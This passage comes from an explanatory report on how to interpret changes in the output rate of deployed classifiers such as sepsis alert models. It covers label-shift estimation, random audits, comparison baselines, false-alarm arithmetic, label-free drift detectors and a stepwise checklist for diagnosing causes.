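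*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes a newer method that does better still in some tests. The method first counts the classes among the cases where the model is most confident. It then works through the remaining cases in order of confidence, updating the estimate after each one. The table gives its results for a photograph classifier after a drastic change in the mix of classes. Lower numbers are better.

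| Method | Mean squared error (thousandths), raw scores | The same, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Expectation-maximization | 14.1 | 3.2 |
| New method | 12.6 | 2.1 |

Simply counting the outputs gave an error of 50.1. An operator who can't calibrate the scores should therefore probably use the confusion matrix, but better options exist for one who can. The change was artificial, so the label shift assumption held exactly, which an operator can't rely on.

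They also tried using the new prevalences to adjust the model's individual decisions. After the drastic change, accuracy rose slightly, but the model found fewer cases of the rare classes. An operator can estimate prevalence for the baseline without changing which patients get alerts.

### When true cases look different

A new disease can make all of these methods fail, because they rely on earlier sick and healthy patients to represent the new ones. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 patients have a new virus, which is not the condition the model is meant to detect, and the model flags 70% of them. With the usual flags on everyone else, the total is 1,300 alerts, or 13%. The formula gives a prevalence of 10.7%, but the true figure is still 2%.

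Now suppose another 1,000 patients have an unfamiliar form of the condition, and the model flags only 5% of them, the same share as for healthy people. The output rate stays at 6.5%, so the formula still gives a prevalence of 2%, although the true figure is 12%. This error is more dangerous because an unchanged output rate doesn't trigger an alarm.

Lipton and colleagues suggest a partial check. The operator reweights the old labelled cases to match the estimated prevalences, then compares their features with those of the new cases. If the new virus produces an unusual X-ray, no mixture of old patients will match, which shows that the assumption has failed. A good match is weaker evidence that the assumption holds, because the same features can go with different labels.

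The methods also can't detect that the list of classes is wrong. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) examines data labelled under a standard that omitted one of the tumour types a classifier could predict. None of the estimation procedures tested revealed the omission, and the researchers had to learn of it from the documentation. For the same reason, a hospital that changes its definition of sepsis should tell whoever maintains the baseline.

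### Counts from outside the model

With an independent measure of prevalence, the hospital no longer has to infer it from the rate. The identity then gives the baseline directly. For the example model,

baseline = 5% + 0.75 × prevalence

Suppose laboratory tests indicate that 6% of this week's patients have the condition. The baseline alert rate is then 9.5%, above the usual 6.5% but below the actual 13%. Higher prevalence explains 3 percentage points of the rise, leaving 3.5 points, or 350 alerts, unexplained. Prevalence could explain the whole rise only if the laboratory were missing more than 40% of cases.

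The outside count must not depend on the model. If doctors order a laboratory test whenever an alert appears, a burst of false alerts leads to more tests, which find mild cases that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The confirmed count then rises and seems to justify the alerts. The hospital can avoid this by counting only patients it tests routinely.

Regional flu surveillance doesn't depend on the hospital's alerts, but it covers different people. The hospital can use data from past winters to convert regional flu rates into an expected alert rate. If its alert rate has typically risen by 0.4 points for every ten extra flu cases per 100,000 residents, then 50 extra cases per 100,000 imply a rise of 2 points and a baseline of 8.5%. The hospital doesn't need to know the model's sensitivity or false positive rate for this, but it has to assume that the model worked normally in those winters.

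### Random audits

The hospital can also create its own labels by having clinicians review a random sample of all patients, both flagged and unflagged, and decide who has the condition. Reviewing only flagged patients is quicker but can't reveal missed cases.

Suppose clinicians review 500 patients in the week with 13% flagged.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 46 | 11 | 57 |
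| Does not have it | 24 | 419 | 443 |
| Total | 70 | 430 | 500 |

The labels alone give a prevalence of 57 / 500, or 11.4%, with a 95% margin of about 2.8 points. The model's outputs can improve on this, because the hospital has them for all 10,000 patients. By chance, the audit included slightly more flagged patients (14%) than the hospital as a whole (13%), so it probably included slightly too many sick ones too. Prediction-powered inference, a method for combining a few labels with many model outputs, corrects for this:

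prevalence = share sick in the audit + w × (output rate for everyone − output rate in the audit)

The simplest version sets the weight w to 1. For yes-or-no outputs, a better choice is roughly the share of flagged patients who are sick minus the share of unflagged patients who are sick. In this audit, that is 66% − 3%, or 0.63. The estimate is then 11.4% + 0.63 × (13% − 14%), or 10.8%, with a margin of error of about 2.1 points. About 900 reviews would be needed to reach that margin with labels alone.

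Unlike the Rogan-Gladen formula, this estimate remains valid if the model has broken, because the labels come from the current week. A broken model only makes the outputs less helpful. If the false positive rate had caused the doubling, w would be about 0.12, and adding the outputs would barely improve on using the labels alone. Fixing w at 1 would then more than double the margin of error.

The audit also measures the model's errors. Clinicians found that the model had flagged 46 of 57 sick patients (81%) and 24 of 443 others (5.4%). Both rates are close to the usual ones, so the model seems to be working and more patients really are sick.

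A much smaller audit can often distinguish between two very different explanations. Among 100 random patients, the hospital would find about 11 true cases on average if there were an outbreak, and two if there were a fault and prevalence had not changed. If the hospital infers an outbreak from six or more cases, it will be wrong about 2% of the time when there is none and will miss a real one about 4% of the time.

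Random audits work poorly for very rare conditions. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, a sample of 500 contains half a case on average. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a classifier to find pregnant women in police crash reports, warns that correcting the count at such a prevalence is meaningless unless the false positive rate is nearly zero. The researchers applied the correction only to reports that an initial search had selected, about 78% of which were true cases. Narrowing the pool makes both labels and corrections more informative, but the estimate omits any case the initial search missed.

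### Choosing a comparison

An operator who can't measure prevalence can still compare the rate with another one. Comparison has an arithmetic advantage, which *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) derives for studies of AI-designed drugs. If two groups have the same sensitivity and false positive rate, subtracting one output rate from the other removes the separate false positive term:

difference in prevalence = difference in output rate / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

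For the doubling from 6.5% to 13%, the estimated rise in prevalence is 8.7 points. If the false positive rate was really 6% in both weeks, the rise is 8.8 points, so the error that distorted the level of prevalence barely affects the change. However, if the false positive rate differs between the groups, the formula will count that difference as a difference in prevalence.

Different comparisons hold different things constant. The table gives the most natural reading of each when the live rate has jumped.

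| Comparison | If it shows the same jump | If it stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Same week last year | A regular season is likely, though this year's cause may differ | An ordinary season is unlikely; an outbreak, fault, loop or attack remains possible |
| Other hospitals with the same model | A fault at one hospital is unlikely; a wide outbreak or a shared release remains possible | A wide outbreak or a shared release is unlikely; a local outbreak, fault or attack remains possible |
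| A frozen older model on the same patients | The new version is not the only cause; the patients or the incoming data have probably changed | The new version or its threshold is the likely cause |
| A fixed set of test inputs | The software or model has changed | The patients, the incoming data or an attack is the likely cause |
| A control group that the outputs don't affect | A feedback loop is not the only cause | The system's own effects are the likely cause |

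Last year's rate is easy to look up, but it is a single observation, and flu seasons can start weeks apart. The hospital may also have replaced the model since then, but rerunning the current model on last year's stored records removes that problem.

Other hospitals provide a useful baseline only if they resemble the hospital being monitored. Alert rates at small hospitals diverged during the sepsis alert surge of 2020, so a small hospital could have found a comparison that made its own rate look either normal or abnormal. The operator should choose the comparison hospitals before an alarm, based on how closely their rates have tracked the monitored hospital's in the past.

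A frozen model receives the same inputs as the live one. If a laboratory link breaks and the software fills in zeros, both may raise more alerts, and the operator might wrongly conclude that the patients are sicker. An older model's alert rate may also stay flat during a real outbreak because the model was never good at detecting the disease.

In principle, running the same two models at two hospitals with different prevalences makes it possible to estimate each hospital's prevalence and each model's sensitivity and false positive rate without labels. Each hospital provides three independent figures, such as the shares of patients flagged by both models, by the first alone and by the second alone, so there are six figures for the six unknowns. The method requires the models' mistakes to be independent once a patient's true condition is known, and each model's error rates to be the same at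 both hospitals. Two versions of one model are a poor choice because they will usually make many of the same mistakes.

Fixed test inputs are the most direct check on software, since the cases can't change. They should enter as early in the process as possible, because a set that goes straight into the model would miss a fault in, for example, the program that converts laboratory units. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, so its operator needs to repeat each question enough times to establish the normal variation. The test set can also miss a fault that affects only some servers, such as Anthropic's routing fault, unless the test requests reach those servers.

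Only a control group, like the one in the Chinese video app's experiment, isolates the system's effect. Any outside trend affects both groups, so comparing them provides little information about an outbreak. In a hospital, withholding alerts from a control group could also put patients at risk.

Combining comparisons quickly narrows the possible causes. If the test inputs still give the usual rate, the older model's rate has jumped along with the live model's, and rates at similar hospitals are unchanged, the cause is probably a change in this hospital's patients or in its incoming data. Checking the laboratory feed and reviewing 100 random patients should usually show which.

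### When to reset the baseline

A baseline period should be long enough to cover normal cycles, and the operator needs evidence that the system worked properly during it. HMRC's pilot would have been a poor choice because it already contained the Northern Ireland fault. A small random audit during the baseline period would guard against choosing a period when the system was already faulty, and would provide the sensitivity and false positive rate needed for later calculations.

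If prevalence changes continuously, the operator must also choose how much recent data to use to estimate it. Lipton and colleagues note that a longer window reduces chance error but makes the estimate less current. In the example hospital, one week of data gives the usual prevalence with a standard error of about 0.33 points, and four weeks reduce that to 0.16. But if prevalence is climbing by one point a week, the four-week average is 1.5 points too low.

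*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same trade-off when updating a classifier. Its method combines several learners with different settings, because nobody knows in advance how fast prevalence will change. It also reuses older data when changes are gradual or cyclical. Both the method and its guarantees assume label shift, so the method would also adapt to some faults as if they were changes in prevalence.

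The hospital can update prevalence automatically every week from laboratory counts, using a rule agreed in advance. The sensitivity and false positive rate should stay fixed until someone measures them again. The baseline then rises in flu season, but a fault that creates false alerts still shows up as a gap between the actual and expected rates. A rolling average of the output rate does not distinguish such a fault from a real rise in flu, and it can also hide a feedback loop.

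A full reset makes sense after a lasting change with a known cause, such as a new model version, a different threshold, a merger with another hospital or a new definition of the disease. A weeks-long alarm isn't a sufficient reason by itself. If the cause is still unknown, the hospital can set a temporary baseline with an expiry date and keep charting against the old one as well.

The engineers who released a new version shouldn't be the only people deciding that its higher alert rate is normal. They know what changed in the software, but clinicians can better judge whether the extra alerts are right and whether staff can handle them. A committee like the one responsible for clinical AI at Michigan could approve a new baseline based on a fresh audit. It should record the old and new baselines, the reason for the change and the date, so that anyone reading the chart later can distinguish a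 change in the patients from a change in the baseline.

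## How far an alarm can be trusted

Even with a well-chosen baseline, a monitor makes mistakes. It flags days that need attention, much as a sepsis model flags patients, so the same arithmetic applies. The share of its alarms that are real, called its positive predictive value, depends on the prevalence of failures and on the monitor's sensitivity and false positive rate. Because failures are rare, that share can be low even for a good monitor.

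### The share of alarms that are real

Suppose a failure is present on 1 day in 200, and a chart raises an alarm on 90% of failure days and on 1% of other days. The table shows what to expect over 2,000 days.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No failure | 20 | 1,970 | 1,990 |
| Total | 29 | 1,971 | 2,000 |

Only 9 of the 29 alarms, or 31%, are real. Catching every failure would raise the share only to 33%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the chart gave a false alarm on 0.27% of normal days, the usual rate for limits set at three standard deviations, 63% of alarms would be real. If failures occurred on only 1 day in 1,000, 8% of the original chart's alarms would be real.

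If failures last and false alarms occur at random, a second alarm the next day raises the chance of a real failure from 31% to about 98%. In practice, a holiday or a cold snap can also push a rate up for several days, so the second alarm usually raises the chance by less.

The table also leaves out days when the system works but the world has changed. Suppose outbreaks raise the rate on another 40 of the 2,000 days, and the chart flags 90% of those too. Of the roughly 65 alarms, 36 would then come from outbreaks, 20 from chance and 9 from failures, so only 14% would point to a failure. Wider limits would remove some of the chance alarms but few of the outbreak alarms. Removing those would require a baseline that accounts for prevalence.

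An operator can estimate the false alarm rate from past periods when the system worked. Sensitivity is harder to measure because there are so few failures. Even if a chart has detected 9 of 10, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%. The operator can instead insert artificial faults into old data and count how many the chart detects.

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports a test of this kind, with shifts of four sizes. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, detected the smallest shift 30% of the time and the largest 90% of the time. The delay fell from about seven days for the smallest shift to two for the largest. The population stability index detected the smallest shift 40% of the time, but averaged 1.6 false alarms per run, compared with 0.2 for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Another common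 measure of the distance between distributions never detected any of the shifts, yet still gave a few false alarms. A monitor's sensitivity therefore depends on the size of the failure, and a figure like 90% means little unless that size is given.

### Fifty rates at once

Suppose the operator watches 50 rates, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per day. If the false alarms are independent, the operator will get at least one on 39% of days when nothing is wrong.

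The share of alarms that are real depends on what the extra charts cover. If they watch 50 separate systems that each fail on 1 day in 200, 31% of alarms are still real, but staff have about five alarms a week to investigate. If they split one system into 50 patient groups, and each failure affects only one group, they produce 9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones in 2,000 days, so fewer than one in 100 is real.

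The operator can cut each chart's false alarm rate to 0.02%, which brings the total back to about 1% a day. To do this, the operator has to widen the limits from 2.6 to 3.7 standard deviations, so a failure that had a 90% chance of detection now has about 55%. Even then, only 22% of the alarms are real.

Several simultaneous alarms are more convincing than one. If the charts were independent, four or more of the 50 would go off on the same day by chance only about once in 600 days. But charts that share patients or a data feed tend to move together, so simultaneous alarms from them are stronger evidence of a change than of a failure.

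### Failures that leave the rate unchanged

A chart can't detect a failure that doesn't change the rate. Suppose a fault scrambles some of the hospital's data, lowering the scores of some sick patients and raising those of some healthy ones. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 40% and the false positive rate rises from 5% to about 5.8%, leaving the overall rate of alerts about the same.

| Per 10,000 patients | Usual week | After the fault |
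|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 160 | 80 |
| False flags | 490 | 570 |
| All flags | 650 | 650 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 120 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 12% |

Missed cases triple while the output rate stays at 6.5%. The rate would stay exactly the same only by coincidence, but it can easily stay close when the condition is rare, because sensitivity then barely affects it. Even if the false positive rate had not risen, the output rate would have dropped only to 5.7%. That is just below the lower control limit of 5.8% under ideal conditions, and well inside the wider limits needed for real hospital data.

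Individual outputs can also change while the totals stay similar. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart. The model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of these changes may be ordinary randomness, but a chart of how often the model chose each option might not have shown any of them.

Concept drift and careful attacks can also leave the rate flat. If half of all failures do so, the share of alarms that are real in the first example drops from 31% to 18%. More importantly, the chart catches only 45% of failures instead of 90%.

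### A national model with a fixed output rate

Some systems fix their output rate by design, for example by flagging the riskiest tenth of patients. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines one such system at the US Veterans Health Administration. The Care Assessment Needs score ranks more than 5 million veterans by their risk of going to hospital or dying within 90 days, and several of the agency's offices treat those at or above the 90th percentile as high-risk. The researchers recalculated each December's scores from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with the veterans' later outcomes.

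| Scores from December | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Average predicted risk | Actual outcome rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10.0% | 1.82% | 3.7% | 3.76% | 18% |
| 2017 | 10.0% | 1.87% | 3.8% | 3.88% | 19% |
| 2018 | 10.0% | 1.84% | 3.9% | 3.89% | 18% |
| 2019 | 10.0% | 1.57% | 3.9% | 3.13% | 16% |
| 2020 | 10.0% | 1.42% | 3.7% | 2.97% | 14% |

Between the first and last years, the positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3% and the false positive rate rose from 8.5% to 8.8%, which meant about 18,300 more false positives. The output rate could not have given a warning, because the ranking holds it at 10%. The average predicted risk would have been little help either, because it was the same in 2020 as in 2016 even though the share of veterans who died or went to hospital had dropped by a fifth.

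Kolla and colleagues describe this change as performance drift and name falling prevalence as one of its causes. Judging by the table, falling prevalence, rather than a failure of the model, appears to explain nearly all of the change at this threshold. The model caught about 48% of true cases in both 2016 and 2020. Had that share stayed exactly the same, the drop in prevalence alone would have lowered the positive predictive value to 14.4% and raised the false positive rate to 8.8%. The false positive rate rises because a system that must flag a tenth of its patients flags more healthy ones when fewer are sick.

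The other proposed cause is a change in the model's inputs. Nineteen inputs, including clinic visits, telephone consultations, blood pressure and laboratory results, shifted noticeably, mostly around the start of the pandemic. But retraining the model without them did not reduce the drift. A monitor of those inputs would have raised alarms at about the right time but led engineers to the wrong repair.

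The model's overall ranking of patients also remained stable, but its risk estimates became less accurate for the patients at highest risk. Guan and colleagues describe the same pattern in seven models of acute kidney injury over nine years. An operator who needs accurate probabilities therefore can't rely on a steady output rate or a steady ranking measure.

The change did affect how the agency could interpret its statistics. The share of high-risk veterans who received a palliative care visit, one of the agency's quality measures, stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020. Among those who received a visit, the share who neither died nor went to hospital within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%.

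### Watching for disagreement

Because the output rate can miss serious failures, researchers have looked for better signals that need no labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes several methods meant to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, including one that trains a second model to estimate the first model's errors.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a three-step method that measures disagreement.

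1. Train the model so that its last layer represents a range of plausible settings instead of a single one.
2. Take many batches of normal cases. For each batch, draw 5,000 alternative sets of answers from that range and record the largest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the model's main answers.
3. Do the same for each new batch, and raise an alarm if the disagreement exceeds a limit that only 10% of normal batches pass.

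The reasoning is that the training data roughly support all the alternative models. If these models disagree unusually often about new patients, the data no longer determine which prediction is right, and the model is more likely to be wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to make models less accurate: heart disease records from new hospitals, a newly collected set of everyday photographs, and tissue slides from a new hospital. They did not test a plain chart of the output rate. The closest method they tested was black-box shift detection, which looks for a change in the distribution of the model's outputs.

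| Method | Cases per batch | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output distribution | 10 | 13% | 7% | 16% |
| Output distribution | 50 | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| D3M | 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| D3M | 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| D3M | 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The figures are the share of shifted batches that each method detected. For the photographs, watching the outputs was hardly better than raising an alarm at random 10% of the time, which would detect 10% of shifted batches. The new photographs had nearly the same mix of subjects as the old ones, so the mix of outputs probably changed little even as the model made more mistakes. With 50 cases, an older disagreement method, Detectron, beat D3M on two of the three datasets, but Detectron needs the original training data and has to train models again during monitoring.

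D3M's results somewhat overstate how well it would work in practice. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that best detected the harmful shifts, but a hospital can't tune a monitor to a failure it hasn't seen. They also counted only runs in which D3M gave false alarms on fewer than 10% of normal batches, though a hospital could apply that check before using the monitor. Results varied widely between runs, especially on the heart disease data. A 10% false alarm rate is also high for daily use. If failures occurred on 1 day in 200, fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real, even if the monitor detected 99% of failures.

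The more distinctive result comes from records of over 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, which were used to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on older records remained about as accurate through 2021, although the half-yearly death rate varied between 3.0% and 4.5%. D3M rarely raised an alarm, while the comparison methods did so more often. The researchers then trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85. Accuracy fell sharply, and every method raised an alarm. D3M's main advantage on these data was therefore that it raised fewer alarms when a change did not reduce accuracy.

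Nguyen and colleagues also prove that if the alternative answers can disagree as much on normal cases as on new ones, D3M's chance of detecting a harmful shift is no better than roughly its false alarm rate. This is more likely when the model is poorly trained. Like other label-free monitors, D3M also misses concept drift when the features stay the same.

### Adding a few labels

A small supply of labels removes that blind spot. Prediction-powered risk monitoring takes the method for combining a few labels with many model outputs and applies it to a continuous stream of cases. In the tests in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), each time step brought 1 labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. A second model guessed the missing labels, and the monitor used the real labels to correct for that model's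 mistakes. The monitor raised an alarm once there was strong enough evidence that the average error since monitoring began had risen by more than a set tolerance.

One test gradually added noise to photographs, and the other gave a small language model harder questions from step 200 onward.

| | Photographs | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error passes the tolerance | Step 600 | Step 280 |
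| Alarm with labels and guesses | About 760 | About 500 |
| Alarm with labels alone | About 800 | About 530 |

A monitor without any labels never raised an alarm in the photograph test. The guessed labels shortened the delay by about 20% in one case and 12% in the other, so most of the benefit came from having any real labels. Better guesses helped, and with GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm on the language model came at about step 450. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with a plain output-rate chart.

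The false alarm guarantee is much stronger than an ordinary chart's because it covers the whole monitoring period. An ordinary chart with a 1% chance of a false alarm each day has an 87% chance of giving at least one within 200 days. In the language model test, the researchers capped the chance of ever giving a false alarm at 15%, and the observed rate stayed below that limit throughout.

The method needs a label at every step, so labels that arrive a month late delay the alarm by a month. It also tracks the average error since the start, which makes it slow to react after a long period with few errors. If a model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 steps and then rises to 30%, the average takes another 333 steps to reach 15%, before allowing for any uncertainty.

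### Toxic comments

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) combined several monitors of a classifier that flags toxic comments, including a plain output-rate monitor, which tracks the share of comments flagged. They trained one version on older comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017. They trained another on the Jigsaw dataset and tested it on 3,000 examples from DynaHate, which people wrote to be difficult for classifiers.

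| Change from the reference data | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comments flagged | −0.1 points | +16.5 points |
| Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | +1.2 points | +13.1 points |
| Alarm from the flagged share | No | Yes |

On Civil Comments, the classifier missed 123 more toxic comments per 10,000 while its output rate barely changed. The other monitors that don't need labels, which tracked wording, uncertainty and average toxicity scores, also stayed below their limits. The alarms came from a count of missed toxic comments, which requires labels, and from the dataset's annotations of attacks on people's identity.

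The reported figures imply that about half of the 2017 comments were toxic. If the same was true of the reference data, sensitivity fell from about 87% to 85% and the false positive rate rose by about two points. The two errors would have almost cancelled out, as in the hospital example.

On DynaHate, the output rate gave an alarm, but it would have been easy to misread. The classifier caught only 71% of toxic comments, and its accuracy of 56% implies that it wrongly flagged about 63% of the harmless ones. A moderator who saw far more flags might have concluded that the classifier was catching an increase in abuse.

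The experiment did not measure a false alarm rate, because each test compared one reference batch with one shifted batch. Xin and colleagues also chose the alarm limits themselves, and an alarm from any one monitor was enough to trigger retraining. If seven independent monitors each raised a false alarm on 1% of normal days, there would be at least one false alarm on about 7% of normal days.

### Simple counts at the Mayo Clinic

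Output monitoring has done better in live use, although against a different kind of failure. The Mayo Clinic's imaging algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week, and staff receive a weekly email listing each algorithm's count. That email and the control charts revealed the two algorithms whose runs had fallen to zero. Cook and colleagues write that before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists were often the first to notice missing results, which delayed their reports.

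Counts were less helpful for diagnosing partial failures. One algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, failed on a growing share of scans each month through much of 2024, while the running average stayed below 5%. Without its output, specialists needed a median of 44 minutes per case instead of 19. They reported failures one by one, but each looked unique. Only an annual review linked most of the failures to new CT scanners, and then specifically to the very large images and thin slices they often produced.

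All these failures stopped an algorithm from producing a result. Cook and colleagues distinguish them from cases in which the software finishes normally but makes an error, such as outlining the wrong region. People have to look at the images to find those errors. The clinic's experience shows that counts can catch real faults early, but the clinic doesn't report how many alarms were false, so the share of alarms that were real is unknown.

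### First warning or distraction

The Mayo Clinic's experience supports the main argument for output monitoring, which is that it takes little work and sometimes reveals a problem before users notice it. A high share of false alarms is acceptable if each alarm takes little work to check. In the first example, reviewing 100 random cases after each of the 29 alarms would take 2,900 reviews, or about 320 for each failure day found. Reviewing 100 cases on each of the 2,000 days would take 200,000 reviews.

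Critics object that many detectable changes do no harm, as in the hospital records that Nguyen and colleagues studied, and that responding to them has drawbacks. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) examines models that keep learning from a stream of labelled cases. More correct alarms went with higher error in 12 of 29 combinations of model, detector and data, and with lower error in only two, possibly because such systems typically discard what they have learned after an alarm, so frequent alarms leave them short of data. The result is a correlation, and it depended considerably on how the researchers defined a correct alarm. It is also a stronger argument against automatic retraining than against having a person investigate.

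The critics are right that only labels can show whether a model has become less accurate, but for rare conditions this can take many reviews. To find out directly that sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 40% at a prevalence of 2%, the hospital would need to review about 1,000 random patients, about 20 of them sick. If it has good reason to think prevalence hasn't changed, it can review 200 flagged patients instead. About 49 of these would be sick in a usual week, and about 25 after the fault. Routine checks of flagged cases can therefore catch a failure that doesn't show in the output rate, with a fifth as many reviews.

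Labels also don't show whether anyone came to harm. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) argue that staff may catch a wrong output, while a correct one may cause harm if it overwhelms the people who must act on it. They cite a language model that advised clinicians at 16 clinics in Kenya. Reviewers judged its advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final records. Yet a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that the investigators attributed to the system. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want hospitals to monitor workload and delays as well as accuracy, and the output count measures workload directly.

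## Finding the cause and deciding what to do

An operator who gets an alarm has to find out why the rate moved and decide whether to keep the system running in the meantime. Most of the useful checks need only records the system already keeps, so it makes sense to do those before involving clinicians or investigators.

### Seven checks, in order

1. Check whether the output count rose or the number of cases fell. If the count is flat, as in the first week of the 2020 sepsis surge, the operator should ask which cases have stopped arriving.
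2. Compare the start of the shift with the logs of software releases, threshold changes and changes at data suppliers. A fault is often the easiest cause to reverse, so it is worth looking for early. The operator should date the shift from the chart before opening the logs. At a company that changes something on one day in five, a three-day window contains at least one change about half the time by chance alone.
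3. Split the rate by site, technical segment and account. Faults tend to follow technical boundaries such as app versions, illness tends to follow places and age groups, and crude attacks often follow accounts or networks.
4. Inspect the scores. A lower threshold raises the alert rate without moving the scores, whereas sicker patients raise scores across a wide range. If software replaces missing data with a default value, many patients may get nearly identical scores.
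5. Rerun stored inputs from before the shift, starting as early in the system as possible. If the outputs clearly differ from the recorded ones, something in the system has changed.
6. Compare with a system that the suspected cause could not have affected, such as the same model at another hospital. This check comes late because the operator needs a suspect before choosing the comparison.
7. Review a random handful of flagged cases. Only this check shows directly whether the flags are right. It comes last because it takes expert time, but if errors could do serious harm, the operator should start it immediately.

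When the hospital's laboratory link broke, the software filled in zeros for a fifth of patients and the alert rate rose from 6.5% to 13.2%. The number of patients is normal and the number of alerts has doubled, so departures are not the cause. Suppose the log lists two changes that week, one to the laboratory software and one to the nurses' alert screen. Splitting the rate by data feed gives 40% for patients whose results came over the broken link and 6.5% for everyone else. Checking the blood values would then reveal the zeros.

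### What usually breaks

Google's experience supports checking the logs early. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined outages over almost 15 years in one of the company's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. A pipeline is a chain of programs that prepares data, trains models and delivers them for use. Most of the outages had little to do with machine learning and more to do with running a system across many computers.

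The Stanford course notes *data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022) report that 60 of the 96 outages had causes not directly related to machine learning, such as mistakes by a scheduling program or data from several sources being joined incorrectly. McGlohon, a Google colleague, gives slightly different figures in the talk *Demystifying ML in Production* (2021): 30% of the problems were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. McGlohon's examples of common causes include poorly tested releases and overloaded servers.

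The Stanford notes add that a large percentage of apparent data shifts on monitoring dashboards come from internal errors, such as missing values filled in incorrectly or the wrong model version, but they give no figure.

The Google study is a weaker guide to what share of output-rate alarms come from faults. It covers one pipeline at one company, and only problems that someone noticed and recorded as outages. That excludes a seasonal rise in flu, or a model that slowly got worse without interrupting anything. The study is good evidence that ordinary software faults are common in machine learning systems, but it can't show how common they are compared with outbreaks or attacks.

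### Telling the causes apart

The next table gives the pattern that each cause typically produces and the test that best separates it from the others.

| Cause | Typical signature | Best test | How conclusive it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed population | The mix of cases changes along with the rate, often over days or weeks | Recalculate the expected rate for the new mix of ages, wards or regions | Moderate, because it covers only the differences that someone recorded |
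| Data or software fault | A step in one technical segment, close to a release | Rerun stored raw inputs, or undo the change for a random part of the traffic | Very strong if the outputs change; a normal result clears only the parts that the test reached |
| Feedback loop | Steady growth over several rounds of retraining | Compare with a random group that the outputs don't affect | Strong if the group existed before the shift; otherwise the test is usually unavailable |
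| Attack | Extra requests, often from a few accounts or at odd hours | Review cases from the accounts with the largest increases | Strong for a crude attack; finding nothing doesn't rule out a skilled one |
| True change in prevalence | Outside counts and similar systems move too | Review a random sample of all cases, flagged and unflagged | Strong for a large change; a small one may take hundreds of reviews |

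Simple arithmetic can test how much of a shift comes from a changed population. Suppose a hospital usually flags 4% of patients under 65 and 12% of older patients, who make up 31% of the total, for an overall rate of 6.5%. If older patients now make up 60%, the expected rate is 8.8%. If the actual rate is 13%, age explains about a third of the rise, and the hospital should keep looking for the cause of the rest.

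### Reviewing a dozen flags

In the doubling example, 66% of the flags are right if prevalence rose, and 12% are right if the false positive rate rose. This gap is wide enough that a clinician can usually tell which change occurred by reviewing 12 randomly chosen flagged patients.

| Correct flags out of 12 | Chance if prevalence rose | Chance if the false positive rate rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.1% | 83% |
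| 3 | 0.4% | 12% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| 6 or more | 93% | 0.1% |

If the hospital concludes that prevalence has risen when five or more flags are correct, it will be wrong about 1% of the time when the cause is a fault, and will miss a real rise about 2% of the time.

The strength of the evidence depends on how many of the dozen flags reviewed are correct. Each correct flag multiplies the odds in favor of higher prevalence by 0.66/0.12, or 5.5, and each wrong flag multiplies them by 0.34/0.88, or 0.39. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, three correct flags favor a fault by about 30 to 1, four favor a fault by only 2 to 1, and five favor higher prevalence by about 6 to 1. If four or five flags are correct, the clinician should review another dozen.

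A middling result may also mean that prevalence and false alarms both rose. If prevalence rose to 6% and extra false alarms account for the rest of the doubling, 37% of the flags are correct, or four or five out of 12 on average.

Reviewers make mistakes too, especially with a condition as hard to define as sepsis. If they misjudge 10% of cases in each direction, the two error rates rise from 1% and 2% to about 7% and 4%. Detecting smaller differences also requires larger samples. Distinguishing between HMRC's 54% success rate in the pilot and its 38% rate in the rollout would take about 100 cases, with a 5% chance of error either way.

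The sample has to be random, because flags that nurses have complained about are more likely than others to be wrong. Alerts on the same patient also overlap, so 12 of them are closer to one piece of evidence than to 12. The clinician should settle every case in the sample, because the first ones settled may not be typical. HMRC's first closed cases made its scheme look far less accurate than it was.

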